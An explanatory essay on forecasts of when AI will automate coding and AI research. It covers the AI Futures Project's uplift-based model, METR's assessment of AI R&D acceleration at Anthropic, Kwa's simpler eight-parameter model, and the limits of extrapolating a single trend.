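The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Its forecasting model projects the supply of compute and human researchers, converts them into effective compute, and sets a threshold for an *automated coder*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. AI then speeds up research, which brings closer a second threshold, the *superhuman AI researcher*, at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. How quickly AI moves from the first threshold to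 the second depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

The first version of the model, which had 33 parameters, used METR's horizons to set the automated-coder threshold. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, points out that the forecast depended heavily on one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Plausible values for it could move the automated coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

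By August 2026 the group preferred to set the threshold by *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

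| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | 4 months later |
| Doubling time of 10 months, not 5 | 21 months later |
| Present uplift of 1.04, his approximate lower bound | 23 months later |

The threshold now matters least of the three guesses. But the present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported a factor of four in April, while METR's study of developers had found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because of who took part.

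In November the group changed its forecast sharply, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current increase. Its central estimate was a factor of 1.9, so AI alone would have raised the speed to

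$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times the old rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, arrive at the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given it a chance of under 4%.

They then kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by that much, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think such a researcher will probably arrive during 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65%. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

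The February 2027 date deserves little weight because the futures that pass the filter come from the edge of a distribution that had just been wrong, and so depend on unusual combinations of parameters. The estimate behind the filter is also uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the assessment, reports that METR's factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, with the same 80% share, AI would have sped up progress by only 8%. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

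Before November, the group had revised its dates in both directions.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, Lifland's median | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's median | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all forecasters | Probably 2027 |

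The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. When the group released its new model around the turn of 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a delay, with autonomous coding now expected in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2033 to 2035 during the second half of 2025. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November, METR's estimate of the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

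### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa's simpler model shows more clearly what limits the feedback. Let $S$ be algorithmic efficiency, $C$ compute, $L$ the number of human researchers and $f$ the share of research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so the labour on each of them rises by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. Efficiency then grows at the rate

$$\frac{S'}{S} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{-\beta}$$

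Kwa estimates that $\alpha$, the return on labour, is around 0.2. If AI takes over 99% of the tasks, the labour available for each remaining task rises a hundredfold, but research output rises only by a factor of $100^{0.2} \approx 2.5$. More compute has a larger effect, so progress in the model is much less explosive than the number of AI researchers would suggest.

The model gives a median of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research, assuming that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. The date is most sensitive to $\beta$, which measures how quickly further improvements get harder, and to how much more capable AI must become to automate further tasks. With $\beta$ at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median moves to 2034. It would be later than 2036 only if $\beta$ were high and automation were slow. METR published these results in February, before its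 assessment of Anthropic. Kwa warned against putting much weight on the exact year, and he doubted that anyone could test the model on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### One trend or separate parts

The best argument for extrapolating measured ability is that a forecaster who extends METR's trend doesn't need a compute requirement or a figure for algorithmic progress, which nobody can measure well. Hardware's share of past gains depends on the order in which someone counts the changes, but that order doesn't affect a finished model's time horizon. The trend also includes the effects of inventions that a forecaster couldn't have listed beforehand, such as training models to reason at length.

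But extrapolating a single trend assumes that the factors behind it will keep growing at the same combined rate. Suppose the horizon now doubles every four months, while compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic progress adds 0.48, and the horizon depends only on the sum of compute and algorithmic progress. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to 2,000 if one of these rates changed immediately.

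| What happens next | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates continue | 4 months | 2.5 years |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 2.8 months | 1.7 years |
| Compute growth falls to 0.2 | 6.9 months | 4.3 years |
| Compute growth falls to 0.2 and algorithms slow in proportion | 14 months | 8.6 years |

A forecast based only on the horizon chart would be 2.5 years in every case. The last row matters because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. In 2025, Whitfill and two colleagues used that assumption to argue that the horizon should grow in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they calculated that models would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend alone implies.

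The recent speed-up may be partly temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the trend will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of developers' compute. For example, a developer that raises reinforcement learning's share of a training budget from 1% to 50% gives it fifty times as much compute without increasing the budget, but can't repeat that increase.

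So far, separated models haven't predicted changes in trend any better than plain trends have. Compute growth hasn't slowed yet, so that part of the objection is untested. Progress did speed up, and METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the speed-up at Anthropic. Unlike a plain trend, a separated model with feedback can represent such a change, but the AI Futures model had given a speed-up of this size a very low probability. Extending the recent doubling time would have worked about as well.

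The choice of method matters more for distant dates. Kwa assumes that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. AI Futures Project also assumes slower growth in compute and human labour further out, which makes the late end of its forecasts later. An extrapolation of two and a half years from December 2026 ends in mid-2029, before such a slowdown would have much effect. A forecaster who extends the same line to 2035 assumes that developers will either keep up the present growth in spending or improve algorithms quickly enough to make up for slower growth.
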